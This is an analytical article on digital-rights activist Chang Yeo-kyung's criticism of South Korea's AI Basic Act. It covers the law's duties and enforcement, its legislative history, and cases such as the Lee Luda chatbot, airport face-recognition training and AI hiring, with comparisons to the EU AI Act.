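# Chang Yeo-kyung's critique of South Korea's AI Basic Act

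## Who is Chang Yeo-kyung, and what does the AI Basic Act do?

Chang Yeo-kyung (장여경, also spelled Jang) is executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a civil society research group in Seoul, and a long-standing critic of South Korean policy on data and artificial intelligence. The country's general AI law, the AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act), took effect on 22 January 2026. Chang's main criticism is that the law places duties on the companies that supply AI but none on the hospitals and employers that use it on people. In an interview with Kim (2026), published in *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The Rights of the 'Affected Person'"), Chang said that a patient misjudged by a diagnostic system cannot demand an explanation from the hospital, whereas in the European Union the hospital would have to give one.

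### From floppy disks to AI policy

The Korean movement for data rights began with a leak from the army. In 1990 Yoon Seok-yang, a private in the Defense Security Command, released files on floppy disks showing that the military was monitoring civilians. Chang tells the story in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, a June 2026 interview, focusing on the lawsuit that followed. The plaintiffs sought damages from the state for using their personal data to monitor them, though nobody had entered their homes or touched them. It was the first Korean suit to assert a right to the privacy of personal information, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognised that citizens have rights over such information. The handling of someone's data could now be a wrong in itself, even without further injury, and much of what Chang has since asked of AI law builds on that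 idea.

Activists founded the Korean Progressive Network Center, known as Jinbonet, in the same year. They wanted to give unions and campaign groups their own network services, such as web hosting and mailing lists, and to scrutinize how the state and companies used the same technology. Chang credits Jinbonet's campaigns with helping to bring about the recognition in 2005 of a right to control one's own personal information and the Personal Information Protection Act of 2011.

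Chang worked first with Jinbonet and later with the Institute for Digital Rights, which Jinbonet and other groups helped set up in 2015. By then, many activists felt that single-issue campaigns could not keep up with national digital policy, which was expanding and becoming more technical. The Institute does research, drafts policy and teaches.

The Institute turned to AI in earnest in 2021, after the Lee Luda chatbot controversy. Chang told Kim that the Institute had seen 3D printing and cloud computing arrive and judged AI to be a different kind of technology. It worked with the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, on the Commission's 2022 AI guidelines, and campaigned against a face-recognition project at the country's airports. In June 2025 it organised an online forum with European groups. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *International Forum Bigtech AI and Human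 Rights* (2025) lists Chang as a speaker there on Korean cases. A publication on the human rights-based approach to AI followed in November. The Institute also belongs to AI Civil Action, a coalition of digital rights, women's and environmental groups that formed in late March 2026 and has made the AI Basic Act its main target.

Accounts differ on how much influence these groups have. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the Seoul law professor Park (2026) names the Institute as one of four organisations that led the civil society side, and cites their political influence as one reason Korea started from a European model. Park thinks that model is a mistake and would prefer separate rules for each sector. Chang remembers civil society having no means of winning against the industry's lobbying in those years.

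### Promotion and regulation in one statute

Article 1 of the Act, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists three purposes: protecting human rights and dignity, improving quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry), which administers the Act, was blunter about the order of priority in a press release that Park quotes. It described the Act as focused on promoting industry and the regulation in it as the "minimum necessary".

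The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) fits that description. Chapter 3, on developing the technology and fostering the industry, now has 17 articles, which include support for start-ups, training data, exports, data centres and regional AI clusters. Chapter 4 has six articles that impose duties on companies (Articles 31 to 36), alongside provisions on ethical principles, voluntary ethics committees and help with certification. The number of articles is only a rough measure, since one strict duty can matter more than a dozen subsidies. It matters more whom the duties bind and whom they protect, which Article 2 determines through four definitions.

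*High-impact AI* (Article 2(4)) has to pass two tests. The system must be capable of seriously affecting human life, physical safety or basic rights, and someone must be using it in a listed area. The list takes in:

- energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport;
- health care and medical devices;
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations;
- judgements with a large effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions;
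- decisions by public bodies, for instance on who qualifies for a service;
- the assessment of pupils up to the end of secondary school.

The government can add areas through the enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in what the Act leaves open. In practice, the category is much smaller than the list suggests. A Science Ministry guideline of January 2026 covers hiring only when it is fully automated. According to Park, the ministry has acknowledged that few current systems qualify, apart from self-driving cars at the higher levels of autonomy.

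An *AI business operator* (Article 2(7)) is a company, organisation, individual or public body that develops and provides AI, or uses a developer's AI to provide products or services. A *user* (Article 2(8)) is whoever receives those products or services. An *affected person*, according to the Vietnamese journal Pháp luật và Phát triển, is an individual whose life, bodily safety or fundamental rights are seriously affected by an AI product or service.

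With software that scores job applicants, the firm that writes it and the firm that resells it are both operators, and the applicant is an affected person. The employer could plausibly be either an operator of the second type or a user. Chang's charge depends on the Science Ministry having read the Act as treating the employer as a user.

### What operators must do

The table lists the duties and the consequences of breaching them. The consequences come from Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a Korean law firm's summary of the Act as passed.

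| Article | Duty of the operator | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI | Fine |
| 31(2)–(3) | Mark the output of generative AI; disclose clearly that realistic synthetic sound, images or video come from AI | Investigation and order; fine for ignoring the order |
| 32 | Manage the risks of very large systems and report to the ministry | Investigation and order; fine for ignoring the order |
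| 33 | Check in advance whether a system is high-impact | None listed |
| 34(1) | Take safety and trust measures for high-impact AI | Investigation and order; fine for ignoring the order |
| 35 | Make an effort to assess the effect of high-impact AI on basic rights | None |
| 36 | Appoint a representative in Korea (larger foreign operators) | Fine |

Some of these duties are light. Under the decree, an operator can give the advance notice required by Article 31(1) on the packaging, in a contract or in a manual. The safety duty in Article 32 applies only to systems that took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology and pose a broad and serious risk. When Park wrote, in early 2026, no Korean model came near that computing threshold.

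Article 34, the most demanding, requires an operator that provides high-impact AI to run a risk management plan, assign people to oversee the system, and keep documents that prove it has done so. The operator also needs plans for protecting users and for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, though it must provide the explanation only "to the extent technically feasible". The minister publishes the detailed measures but can only recommend that operators comply with them. The decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of these duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector.

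Article 34 and the notice under Article 31 protect users. Under the Act's general principles, affected persons should also receive clear and meaningful explanations of the main criteria and principles behind an AI decision, according to a summary by the Taiwanese university NYCU. Chang objects in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)* that affected persons have no procedure for obtaining an explanation or contesting a decision. Park finds that only one of the specific duties is aimed at affected persons, the impact assessment in Article 35. Operators need only "endeavor" to carry one out. Public bodies must give priority to assessed products, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to do an assessment, but the ministry cannot order one or fine a company for not doing one.

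Nor does the Act ban any use of AI, as the EU's does.

### Investigations and fines

Article 40 lets the Science Ministry open an investigation when it discovers or suspects a breach, or receives a report or complaint. It can then order the operator to stop or correct the breach. The maximum fine under Article 43 is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, and Shin & Kim list three grounds for it: failing to give users the advance notice, failing to appoint a Korean representative, and disobeying an order. So if a company sells a high-impact loan-scoring system without any plan for explaining its results, it can be fined for this only if the ministry investigates and issues an order, and the company disobeys it.

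Digital Today reported that the government has deferred fines for at least a year from the Act's entry into force and plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations. A fine in an ordinary case is therefore unlikely before late January 2027.

### How the Act came about, and how it has changed

The main dates, for which Park is the fullest source, are these:

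- **July 2021 to May 2024.** Members of the 21st National Assembly file eleven AI bills. A subcommittee approves a merged text in February 2023, but it lapses with the Assembly's term after civil society groups and the Human Rights Commission object, not least to a clause on the principle "permit first, regulate later".
- **May to November 2024.** The 22nd Assembly opens and nineteen bills follow, twelve from the opposition, five from the then ruling party and two from both. The science committee merges them on 26 November. "High-risk AI" becomes "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that later died.
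- **December 2024.** On the 17th the Legislation and Judiciary Committee waves the text through, its chair remarking that a later amendment could deal with anything unfinished. On the 26th the full Assembly passes it, in the middle of the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and with what Choi (2025), in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, calls "overwhelming bipartisan support".
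- **January 2025 to January 2026.** The government promulgates the Act on 21 January 2025. A bill to postpone it by three years finds no majority in committee. The final decree appears on 21 January 2026, and the Act takes effect the next day.

Chang sees some gains from this process. It removed the "permit first" clause, added the impact assessment, and put "affected person" in the definitions, which Chang thinks is worth having even without specific protections attached. Like civil society, the lawmaker who proposed the term "high-impact AI", a former Google employee, wanted the law to protect affected people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*.

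The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it came into force. The changes took effect in two stages, which Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes. The first, from 22 January 2026, reorganised the presidential committee on AI strategy and widened support for specialists. The second, from 21 July, is mostly about demand and investment. Public bodies must give priority to AI products when they buy (Article 16(3)), the state may pay part or all of the cost of AI services for people who have difficulty using them (Article 17-2), a public venture fund can back AI start-ups (Article 18(3)), and universities and companies can set up licensed AI research institutes (Article 22-2).

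One of the July changes, Article 3(5), gives "AI-vulnerable groups" a say in policy. The ministry's draft decree of May 2026 includes jobseekers, farmers and women returning to work in these groups. But in the Act, the term refers to people who have trouble accessing AI products. Jobseekers qualify because they may lack access to a good AI service, and they gain no right against an employer whose software rejects their application.

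The government plans a change that would address Chang's complaint. Under the final version of the national AI Action Plan, dated 25 February 2026, the Science Ministry is to prepare an amendment that replaces "user" with "affected person" as the person the Act protects, and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the organisations that use AI. The ministry has set up a task force for this. Park, who helped draft that part of the plan, was unsure how much of it would reach the final bill.

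## Which cases led Chang to call for binding AI rules?

Chang's demand that the law protect the people on whom AI is used grew out of disputes that mostly began before the Act existed. The earliest were about whether a company or ministry may train AI on messages, photographs and records that people gave it for some other reason.

### From pseudonyms to raw data

In January 2020 the National Assembly amended three statutes on personal data, known as the "data three laws". The most important change for AI was to the rules on pseudonymised data in the Personal Information Protection Act. Pseudonymising a record means removing or replacing whatever directly identifies the person, so a hospital file might show a 47-year-old diabetic under a code instead of a name. Anyone with the key, or enough other information, can still work out who the patient is. Since August 2020 organisations have been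 able to use such data without consent for statistics, archiving in the public interest and "scientific research", which the statute defines broadly enough to include technology development and privately funded research.

Supporters saw a way to open up data for new industries while keeping names out of it. Data rights groups objected that a company could call almost any product development research. Chang and four other activists raise the same worry in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They warn that the police could invoke pseudonymisation to get round data protection law, or train algorithms in the name of research and then put them straight into service. Chang told Kim that AI training should require separate consent, whereas companies now include it in the blanket consent people give when they sign up for a service. Chang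 also conceded that asking each person in advance is hardly practical when a system learns from data on millions of people.

Companies wanted the raw data too. In *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"*, a ZDNet Korea report, Bang (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which have to learn from pedestrians' posture and small movements, so anonymised or pseudonymised footage is often not enough. The government had let selected projects use unaltered video and voice recordings under a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary exemption that normally lasts two years and never more than four. One such project, which the Science Ministry approved in May 2026, films a hospital trauma room, where many patients are unconscious and are asked for consent afterwards. The patent attorney Kwon (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, supports such trials but points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers whose data they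 use never applied to take part.

When Chang spoke to the Heinrich Böll Foundation in June 2026, the Assembly was considering a bill to make the exemption permanent. Chang said that, strictly speaking, one could see it as "a dismantling of core principles" of data protection law, and noted that the Assembly had already allowed personal data to be used without consent to develop autonomous vehicles.

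The bill, which the Assembly passed on 20 August, lets an organisation apply to the Privacy Commission, the data protection regulator, to train AI on personal data that it lawfully collected for another purpose. The organisation must show that pseudonymised or anonymised data would not be enough and that the project meets a public or social need, and it must take stronger security measures. If the data are sensitive, it must also assess the risks beforehand. The Commission decides within 30 days, or within 15 if it has already ruled on a similar case. The exception takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* in the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). A draft decree that the Commission published on 23 November 2026 would also require organisations to name a responsible person and destroy data they no longer need.

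The Commission argues that exemptions under industry promotion laws could not guarantee enough protection, and that a permanent rule under a specialised regulator is safer. Its chair, Song Kyung-hee, described the exception as a reasonable widening of data use with supervision to match. This defence has some merit, because a regulator that examines each application does provide a check, and "dismantling" is a strong word for that. But the regulator's approval replaces that of the people whose data is used. The safeguards Bang lists include a notice in the company's privacy policy and a public register on the Commission's website, but they don't include notifying the people concerned or letting them refuse.

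### Lee Luda

In December 2020, the start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It had about 750,000 users within two weeks, and the company suspended it after roughly three. According to an editorial note to Chang's interview with Kim, Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 100 million items of conversation by real women in their twenties, taken from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging service. Users of two of the company's other apps, TextAt and Science of Love, had submitted the chats. The company had used the messages of about 600,000 people without authorisation and had neither deleted nor encrypted the personal details in them. Many of those people may never have used either app, since someone else in the chat could have submitted it.

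Scatter Lab's defence relied on the kind of blanket consent that Chang complains about. Its privacy policies listed the development of new services among the purposes that users accepted by logging in. In April 2021 the Privacy Commission held that users had not thereby agreed to the training of a chatbot. It imposed financial penalties and ordered the company to correct its practices. More than four years later, in August 2025, a court ordered damages for people whose data the company had misused, which was the first ruling of its kind according to the note.

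The Privacy Commission's penalties concerned data and did not address the demeaning remarks that the chatbot, Lee Luda, had made about lesbians and gay men, disabled people and Black people. The Institute took a complaint to the National Human Rights Commission, which dismissed it because Lee Luda was not a human being. Chang compared this to reporting a faulty care robot to the consumer agency and being told that the agency cannot act because the robot is not a person. Because the complaint had failed on jurisdiction, the Institute began pressing the Human Rights Commission to take a position on AI, which led to the 2022 guidelines.

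The Privacy Commission's inquiry also led Chang to put great weight on a legal duty to document how a system was made. According to Chang, the commission asked Scatter Lab how many children under 14 were in the data, and the company replied that it did not know because it had kept no record. The editorial note says the company collected the data of about 200,000 under-14s without their guardians' consent. These accounts could both be true if that figure counts all under-14s who signed up for the apps and the commission was asking only about the training set, but the interview does not make this clear. A regulator cannot judge whether a company has protected children if the company never recorded which messages came from them. Without a legal duty to document, keeping poor records gives a company an advantage in an investigation.

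### The airport faces

Chang's best-documented case began in April 2019, when the Justice Ministry and the Science Ministry set out to build an AI system for airport immigration halls. The system was meant to recognise travellers' faces, track them through the hall and flag "abnormal" behaviour. To develop it, the government let private companies train their software on photographs border officers had on file. The public learned of this in October 2021.

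According to Chang and colleagues, the project started with 320 million immigration records and removed those with unsuitable or damaged photographs. This left about 57.6 million records on Koreans and 120 million on foreigners, which most press accounts reported as "170 million". Each record included a photograph of the person's face, passport number, nationality, year of birth and sex. The companies worked in a laboratory the government had set up, without clear service contracts, on the understanding that the ministries would later choose the best performers.

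A state agency under the Science Ministry ran the project and was open about its commercial purpose. It valued the face data at 500 billion to 1 trillion won, and noted that companies would otherwise have to pay each person 20,000 to 100,000 won for consent. It also expected the technology to spread to banking and shopping.

The figure of 170 million is reliable, and the headline of Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* also gives it. The article's text says 1.7 billion, which must be an error because it is more than five times the number of records the project started with. The number of companies is less certain, since Chang and colleagues report 12 and the newspaper reports 24.

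The Justice Ministry gave two defences. First, it cited the Immigration Act, which lets officers use biometric data for entry and departure inspections. Chang and colleagues reply that this covers comparing a traveller with the photograph in that traveller's own file, but not picking one face out of a moving crowd or building software to do it. Second, the ministry said the companies were contractors. Korean law normally requires consent to give data to a third party, but it is more lenient about giving data to a contractor.

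Chang attacked the contractor argument in a speech outside the Board of Audit and Inspection on 27 January 2022, which Son reported for the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. Chang said that more than ten companies had used the data to improve their products and many had obtained patents, yet the ministry could not name the company to which it had outsourced the work. Companies that lost the competition would still keep their improved software, Chang added. Chang called "outsourcing" a pretext for avoiding data protection law and said the Science Ministry, which had funded the project, bore the greatest responsibility.

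The Privacy Commission sided with the government, accepting the Immigration Act as a legal basis, but fined the Justice Ministry 1 million won (about 700 US dollars) for notifying people late about the outsourcing. The ministry had also installed hundreds of cameras at airports to collect footage of real passengers. The Commission said that recognising faces and movements would need a separate legal basis, but it did not rule on legality because nobody had yet used the footage.

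About twenty Koreans and foreigners, with help from civil society groups, then tried to find out whether their own faces had been in the training set. Only the Justice Ministry could tell them, and it refused, saying it could not identify individuals from facial data alone. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the companies had received passport numbers, unless the ministry had since separated the numbers from the images. The applicants took the refusal to a mediation committee, which dismissed their request because the ministry had by then destroyed the data and closed the laboratory. More than half of the original records had gone into the training set, so anyone who had crossed the border several times was probably in it, but none of the applicants could prove that their own face had been used.

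Two other challenges also failed. Four organisations, including the Institute, asked the Board of Audit and Inspection to investigate. In a joint statement quoted by 한국법률일보, they said that no other state had given real people's faces to private firms to develop technology and win patents. The Board closed the case for lack of sufficient grounds. The groups also supported constitutional complaints, the last of them in July 2022. On 26 February 2026, the Constitutional Court unanimously dismissed these complaints without ruling on whether the project had been lawful. According to Asia Business Daily, the judges reasoned that the complainants no longer had an interest to protect because the project had ended in December 2021 and the ministry had destroyed the data in March 2022. The judges also saw no concrete risk of a repeat, because the minister had told them that no similar project was planned.

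Chang gave the Heinrich Böll Foundation two explanations of why the case failed. The first, which the court also gave, is that the project was over. The second is that the complainants had to prove their data had been used while the state refused to confirm it. This second explanation is not part of the court's reported reasoning. It describes what happened to the access requests and the mediation, and what would have happened in a suit for damages. Chang also said that even the judiciary can be captured by a faith in technological solutions. That too goes beyond the reported ruling, which rests on an ordinary rule of procedure.

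Public criticism stopped the project, which Chang counts as a success. Because the project had stopped, the rule kept courts from examining it. By then, the companies had already trained their systems. Chang says they kept their intellectual property and advertised exports of the technology to the United States.

This case explains much of Chang's preference for duties that apply before anyone is harmed. A suit for damages requires a victim who can show what caused the injury. Chang told Kim that human rights standards had moved towards prevention for this reason, and that they use the term "affected" people to include those a system has not yet harmed but may.

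### Cameras in the street

The state could at least cite an immigration law for what it did at the airport. Chang and colleagues doubt that it has even that for police cameras that recognise people in public places. Their joint 2025 report is Chang's fullest published work on the subject.

The National Police Agency and two ministries spent 32.5 billion won, about 22 million US dollars, on what the police call intelligent CCTV, software that identifies people by face and behaviour and tracks them from camera to camera. The police finished testing it in the control centre of Anyang, a city south of Seoul, in November 2023. They then set aside another 750 million won to connect it to their national systems and extend it across the country. The original justification was finding missing children and suspects. The police plan for 2024 to 2028 goes much further, with a real-time crime centre,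 software that rates the risk posed by individual stalkers and sex offenders, and a pool of data for training police AI. By 2024 the pool already drew on 297 types of data, 172 of them from outside the police.

The legal basis that Chang and colleagues found is the police organisation law's article on supporting research and development. It lets the police fund and test a prototype, but the report calls it unclear whether they may also use one in the street. Chang and colleagues compare the plan with police data-analysis laws in Hesse and Hamburg, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down in February 2023 because they set hardly any limit on what the police could analyse beyond the aim of preventing crime. They add that the EU prohibits the police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions; the Korean Act has no such ban.

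The police justify the programme by public safety, citing a rise in random attacks on strangers. They say only that they may lawfully use the data and will use it for limited purposes such as preventing crime. They also point to oversight, since police bodies assess the human rights impact of each annual plan and report to the Human Rights Commission. The report argues that an agency's assessment of its own projects is not independent, and calls for an outside body with access to the data and the algorithms, involved from the planning stage. The report shows that the police have built and tested the system and intend to expand its use, but it does not document anyone whom the system has misidentified. It objects to powers without a clear legal limit before any injury is known, and Chang would say that this is the right time to object.

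### Graded by a machine

Hiring shifted Chang's attention from the data that goes into a system to the judgement that comes out. Korean employers use AI to score recorded interviews and tests. In a Labour Ministry survey cited by Moon (2026), in *"내가 떨어진 이유가 AI 때문?"*, 21.7 per cent of the 396 large companies that answered used AI this way. Moon, who chairs the Green Party's science and technology committee, adds that the law on hiring procedures does not oblige employers to tell applicants about it. Rejected applicants may therefore never learn that software assessed them.

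Public institutions were easier for campaigners to target than private firms because citizens can demand their documents. In 2020 Jinbonet, Chang's former organisation, filed disclosure requests with public institutions that used AI interviews and went to court over information they withheld. Chang told Kim that one public institution, when asked why it had rejected a candidate, replied only that it had bought the system from another company, which had given the candidate a B. Chang also told the Heinrich Böll Foundation about an applicant with a "level 2 rating" that neither the applicant nor the employer could interpret. Chang names no institution in either case, so outsiders cannot check how typical these answers are.

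The institution defended itself by replying that the grade came from the supplier. According to Chang, suppliers in turn cite trade secrets or the nature of the technology, since even the developers of a deep-learning model can't tell why it produced a given result. Chang recalls a Google representative telling a conference at Seoul National University in 2019 that anyone who wants an accurate tool for diagnosing cancer must give up transparency. A biopsy can confirm whether a tumour is cancerous, so the accuracy gained in return can at least be measured. This is much harder in hiring, because an employer never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done in the job. Chang and colleagues say that public institutions adopted recruitment systems without properly assessing how well the systems performed.

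Article 37-2 of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act seems made for such applicants. It lets people refuse a decision, or demand an explanation of it, if a fully automated system made it and it seriously affects their rights or duties. But Chang pointed out to Kim that a little human involvement was enough to exempt a decision from the similar European rule. A Korean employer could argue the same if a recruiter looks at the B and then signs the rejection letter. The Science Ministry's guideline on high-impact AI makes the same distinction, so the recruiter's signature may leave the applicant unprotected by either law.

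## What did Chang object to in the bills, the Act and its decree?

In 2023, Chang objected mainly to a clause that would have allowed AI by default. By January 2026 that clause was gone, and Chang was mainly criticising the exemption of hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI on people.

### "Permit first, regulate later"

On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the National Assembly's science committee approved a bill containing the principle "permit first, regulate later", which would let companies develop and sell AI by default and have the state restrict it only afterwards. Oh Byung-il, the president of Jinbonet and an ally of Chang, wrote for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) that the government had taken this approach since its national AI strategy of December 2019. That strategy, he wrote, relied mainly on ethical codes that companies would apply to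 themselves.

According to Oh, who opposed the principle, industry, sympathetic experts and conservative newspapers defended it by arguing that the EU was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, and that Korea had no reason to hurry while its own companies, such as Naver and Kakao, were building large models. The Science Ministry itself made a milder version of this argument in 2024, when it said that AI was at too early a stage for more than minimal regulation. A country with its own AI companies has more to lose from a badly drafted rule than one that only buys the technology.

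Chang called the principle a "poison clause" in the interview with Kim but did not say why. In their 2025 report, Chang and colleagues explained that the bill had no provisions for controlling the risks of AI or making companies responsible for them. Regulation was to come later, but the bill did not specify how. Allowing AI by default would also have left critics to prove that a system was harmful, and the airport case suggests that they might have been able to prove little.

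The ministry answered the groups' objections in writing in April 2023. That August the Human Rights Commission advised the Speaker to remove the principle and add human rights impact assessments. The ministry eventually dropped the principle and said it had taken account of civil society's views. Chang and colleagues say the ministry changed nothing else of substance and told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated" the objections.

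The clause reappeared in two bills after the 2024 election. One of them, by Kim Woo-young, was also the only bill to distinguish clearly between those who provide an AI system and those who operate it for their own work. Chang now finds this distinction missing from the Act. In a joint opinion of 31 October 2024, the Institute and three other groups supported the distinction and opposed the clause, but the Assembly adopted neither.

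### Eleven bills or nineteen

Chang told Kim that the ministry had pushed the law through far too fast and without public debate. After the new Assembly opened on 30 May 2024, civil society groups spent the summer drafting their own bill, which they planned to file in August. Chang recalled that by then there were already 19 bills, mostly from members of the subcommittee that would review them, and that they differed only slightly. Chang had seen the same pattern with an insurance bill in the previous Assembly and saw it as a lobbying strategy in which the industry kept backups ready.

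The number does not fit the date, since the joint opinion lists 11 pending bills at the end of October and the committee merged 19 bills on 26 November. Chang probably confused the two counts.

Eight of the 11 bills in the joint opinion define high-risk AI in much the same way and give companies much the same duties. According to Chang and colleagues, one of the eight, which every member of the then ruling party signed, was in effect the government's own. Other bills were quite different. Hwang Hee's gave users a right to an explanation and a right to object or refuse, and Kwon Chil-seung's would have banned some kinds of AI. Lobbying may well explain part of the similarity among the eight, but Chang offers no direct evidence for it. The similarity alone does not show that industry arranged it, since members could also have copied the bill that had just lapsed.

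Chang also told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the process had excluded civil society and that the Human Rights Commission's views "were not reflected in the process at all". This is too strong, since the groups submitted opinions in July and October 2024 and the science committee held a public hearing that September. According to Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*, experts at the hearing stressed the need for regulation, though one professor also asked for special exceptions to speed up innovation. The Assembly also did part of what the Commission had recommended in 2023. The Act has no "permit first" clause and includes an impact assessment, though a weak one.

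Chang has a better case that the law was rushed. The review subcommittee discussed the bill at only two meetings, as Oh noted in another article for APC in early 2025. The groups had asked for a special committee that would include members from other fields, but the science committee kept the bills. When the Judiciary Committee passed the merged text in December, members still disagreed about its scope and copyright in training data. The ministry answered that "follow-up legislation can be enacted", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

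Chang sees the same haste in the later Special Act on Data Centers. The science committee handled that bill without consulting the committees responsible for the environment, and AI Civil Action learned of it only after the committee had finished. The full Assembly passed it within days.

### What the Act left out

The groups gained more than the three things Chang lists, because the merged text also added investigations and small fines. Hardly any of the bills pending in October 2024 penalised a company for neglecting its duties, and none did so for high-risk AI. The ministry had said that penalties needed a social consensus, and the groups asked in their joint opinion whether the other provisions didn't need one too. The investigation clause drew objections in the Judiciary Committee.

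The groups did not get any bans. In their joint opinion, they cited the EU, which prohibits practices such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped off the internet, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Only Kwon's bill, out of 11, had a similar article, and it left the choice of what to ban to the enforcement decree while writing broad exceptions into the statute. The groups argued that a system is harder to ban once a company has built it, because the company will resist, and that letting firms invest in products the state may later prohibit is also bad industrial policy.

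The Act's official list of articles, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, has no heading for prohibited AI. Some systems that the EU bans may still be unlawful in Korea, because data protection law applies, as it did in the airport case. But a regulator has to decide this case by case, whereas under the EU's list a company knows in advance that it may not, for instance, use AI to read its employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

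The Act also exempts AI used for national defence or security, although the joint opinion had asked the Assembly to consider putting military and intelligence systems on the high-risk list. Oh called the exemption a "toxic clause".

Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the Act "remains heavily centered on supporting the AI industry". Yang (2025) takes a similar but milder view in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article in a social policy journal. Yang describes the Act as a mixture of the European model, which stresses basic rights, and the American one, which stresses industry, with somewhat more weight on industry.

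### From KT to the patient

The ministry released a first draft of the decree in September 2025 and opened a revised one for public comment on 12 November. It added no areas to the Act's list of high-impact AI. Lee (2025) gives an example of what this leaves out in *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*, a report for the newspaper Hankyung. Hyundai Steel had put robotic patrol dogs into its Dangjin plant in August 2025, and critics said they were there to monitor workers. The dogs would probably not count as high-impact, because the decree and its guidelines generally exclude surveillance that poses no direct danger to life or physical safety.

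Chang considers the treatment of users the Act's biggest problem and explained it to Kim with an example. A global company such as IBM or Microsoft develops a general-purpose model. KT, a Korean telecommunications company, buys it and adapts it for the domestic market. A hospital then uses KT's system to help decide whether a patient needs surgery or how soon to admit them. If the system gets it wrong, the patient will want an explanation from the hospital. Under the ministry's rules, Chang said, legal responsibility extends to KT but not to the hospital, on the reasoning that the hospital only used the technology.

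Lee's report supports this reading of the draft. It says the ministry classed hospitals that use AI for diagnosis, companies that use it for hiring and banks that use it to assess loans as mere "users", who need not explain their use of it. The government's AI Action Plan, published a month after the final decree, still lists as work to be done a clearer division of duties for organisations that use AI. This suggests that the final decree still classed hospitals as users.

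The Act's wording leaves open whether a hospital that provides a service using AI is an operator providing an "AI service". More than a year before the ministry answered, the joint opinion had raised the question of whether a hospital was an operator or a user. The exemption is therefore the ministry's interpretation, and a court or a future minister could disagree.

KT's own position is clearer, because under the draft guidelines a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own system has changed the model's purpose and becomes a high-impact developer. The table compares each party's obligations under the Korean Act, as the ministry interprets it, with those in the text of the EU AI Act.

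| Party | Korean AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Global developer | Safety duties, if the system passes the computing threshold | Must give KT technical documentation |
| KT | Must notify the hospital, manage risks, keep documents, and plan for explanations and user protection | Must manage risks, document the system and give the hospital instructions |
| Hospital | No duties | Must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents |
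| Patient | Should receive an explanation in principle, but has no procedure for getting one | Can complain to a regulator; can demand an explanation from the hospital for some systems only |

KT may have fewer duties than the table shows, since the decree's exemption for digital medical products will often cover a diagnostic tool. The patient can report KT to the Science Ministry, which may then investigate. Malpractice law still applies to the hospital, but the patient would have to prove what went wrong.

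Calling the hospital an operator would not by itself solve the problem Chang raised. Article 26(3) of the draft decree excused an operator from the main high-impact duties if the developer of the system it took over had already carried out all or some of them and the operator did not significantly change how the system worked. A hospital that ran KT's software as delivered could have relied on this.

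### What the EU requires of a hospital

Chang told Kim that, besides the explanation to patients, EU law requires organisations that use AI to provide documents when a regulator investigates. The EU does put duties on these organisations, which it calls deployers, so the basic contrast with Korea holds. But Chang's example is weaker in its details, because most of the documentation is the provider's job. The deployer mainly has to keep the system's logs and cooperate with the authorities.

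The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU Act covers only systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A tool that looks for cancer in a scan usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover those. A patient misdiagnosed by such a tool would therefore have no right under that article to an explanation from a European hospital either. Chang's other example, the job applicant graded B, makes the point better, because an EU employer would have to tell the applicant about the system and, on request, explain its role in the decision.

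Timing weakens the contrast further. The EU originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its high-risk rules. When Chang made the comparison in January 2026, no deployer in Europe yet owed anyone an explanation under Article 86, although deployers were already subject to the bans and had to make sure their staff understood AI. In June, Chang acknowledged to the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the EU was retreating and that even the duty on staff was under debate, but maintained that Korea was deregulating faster.

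### An older right to an explanation

Chang's example leaves out a right that some Koreans already have under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act. The article has applied since 15 March 2024 and binds whoever handles the personal data, including hospitals and employers that count as "users" of AI.

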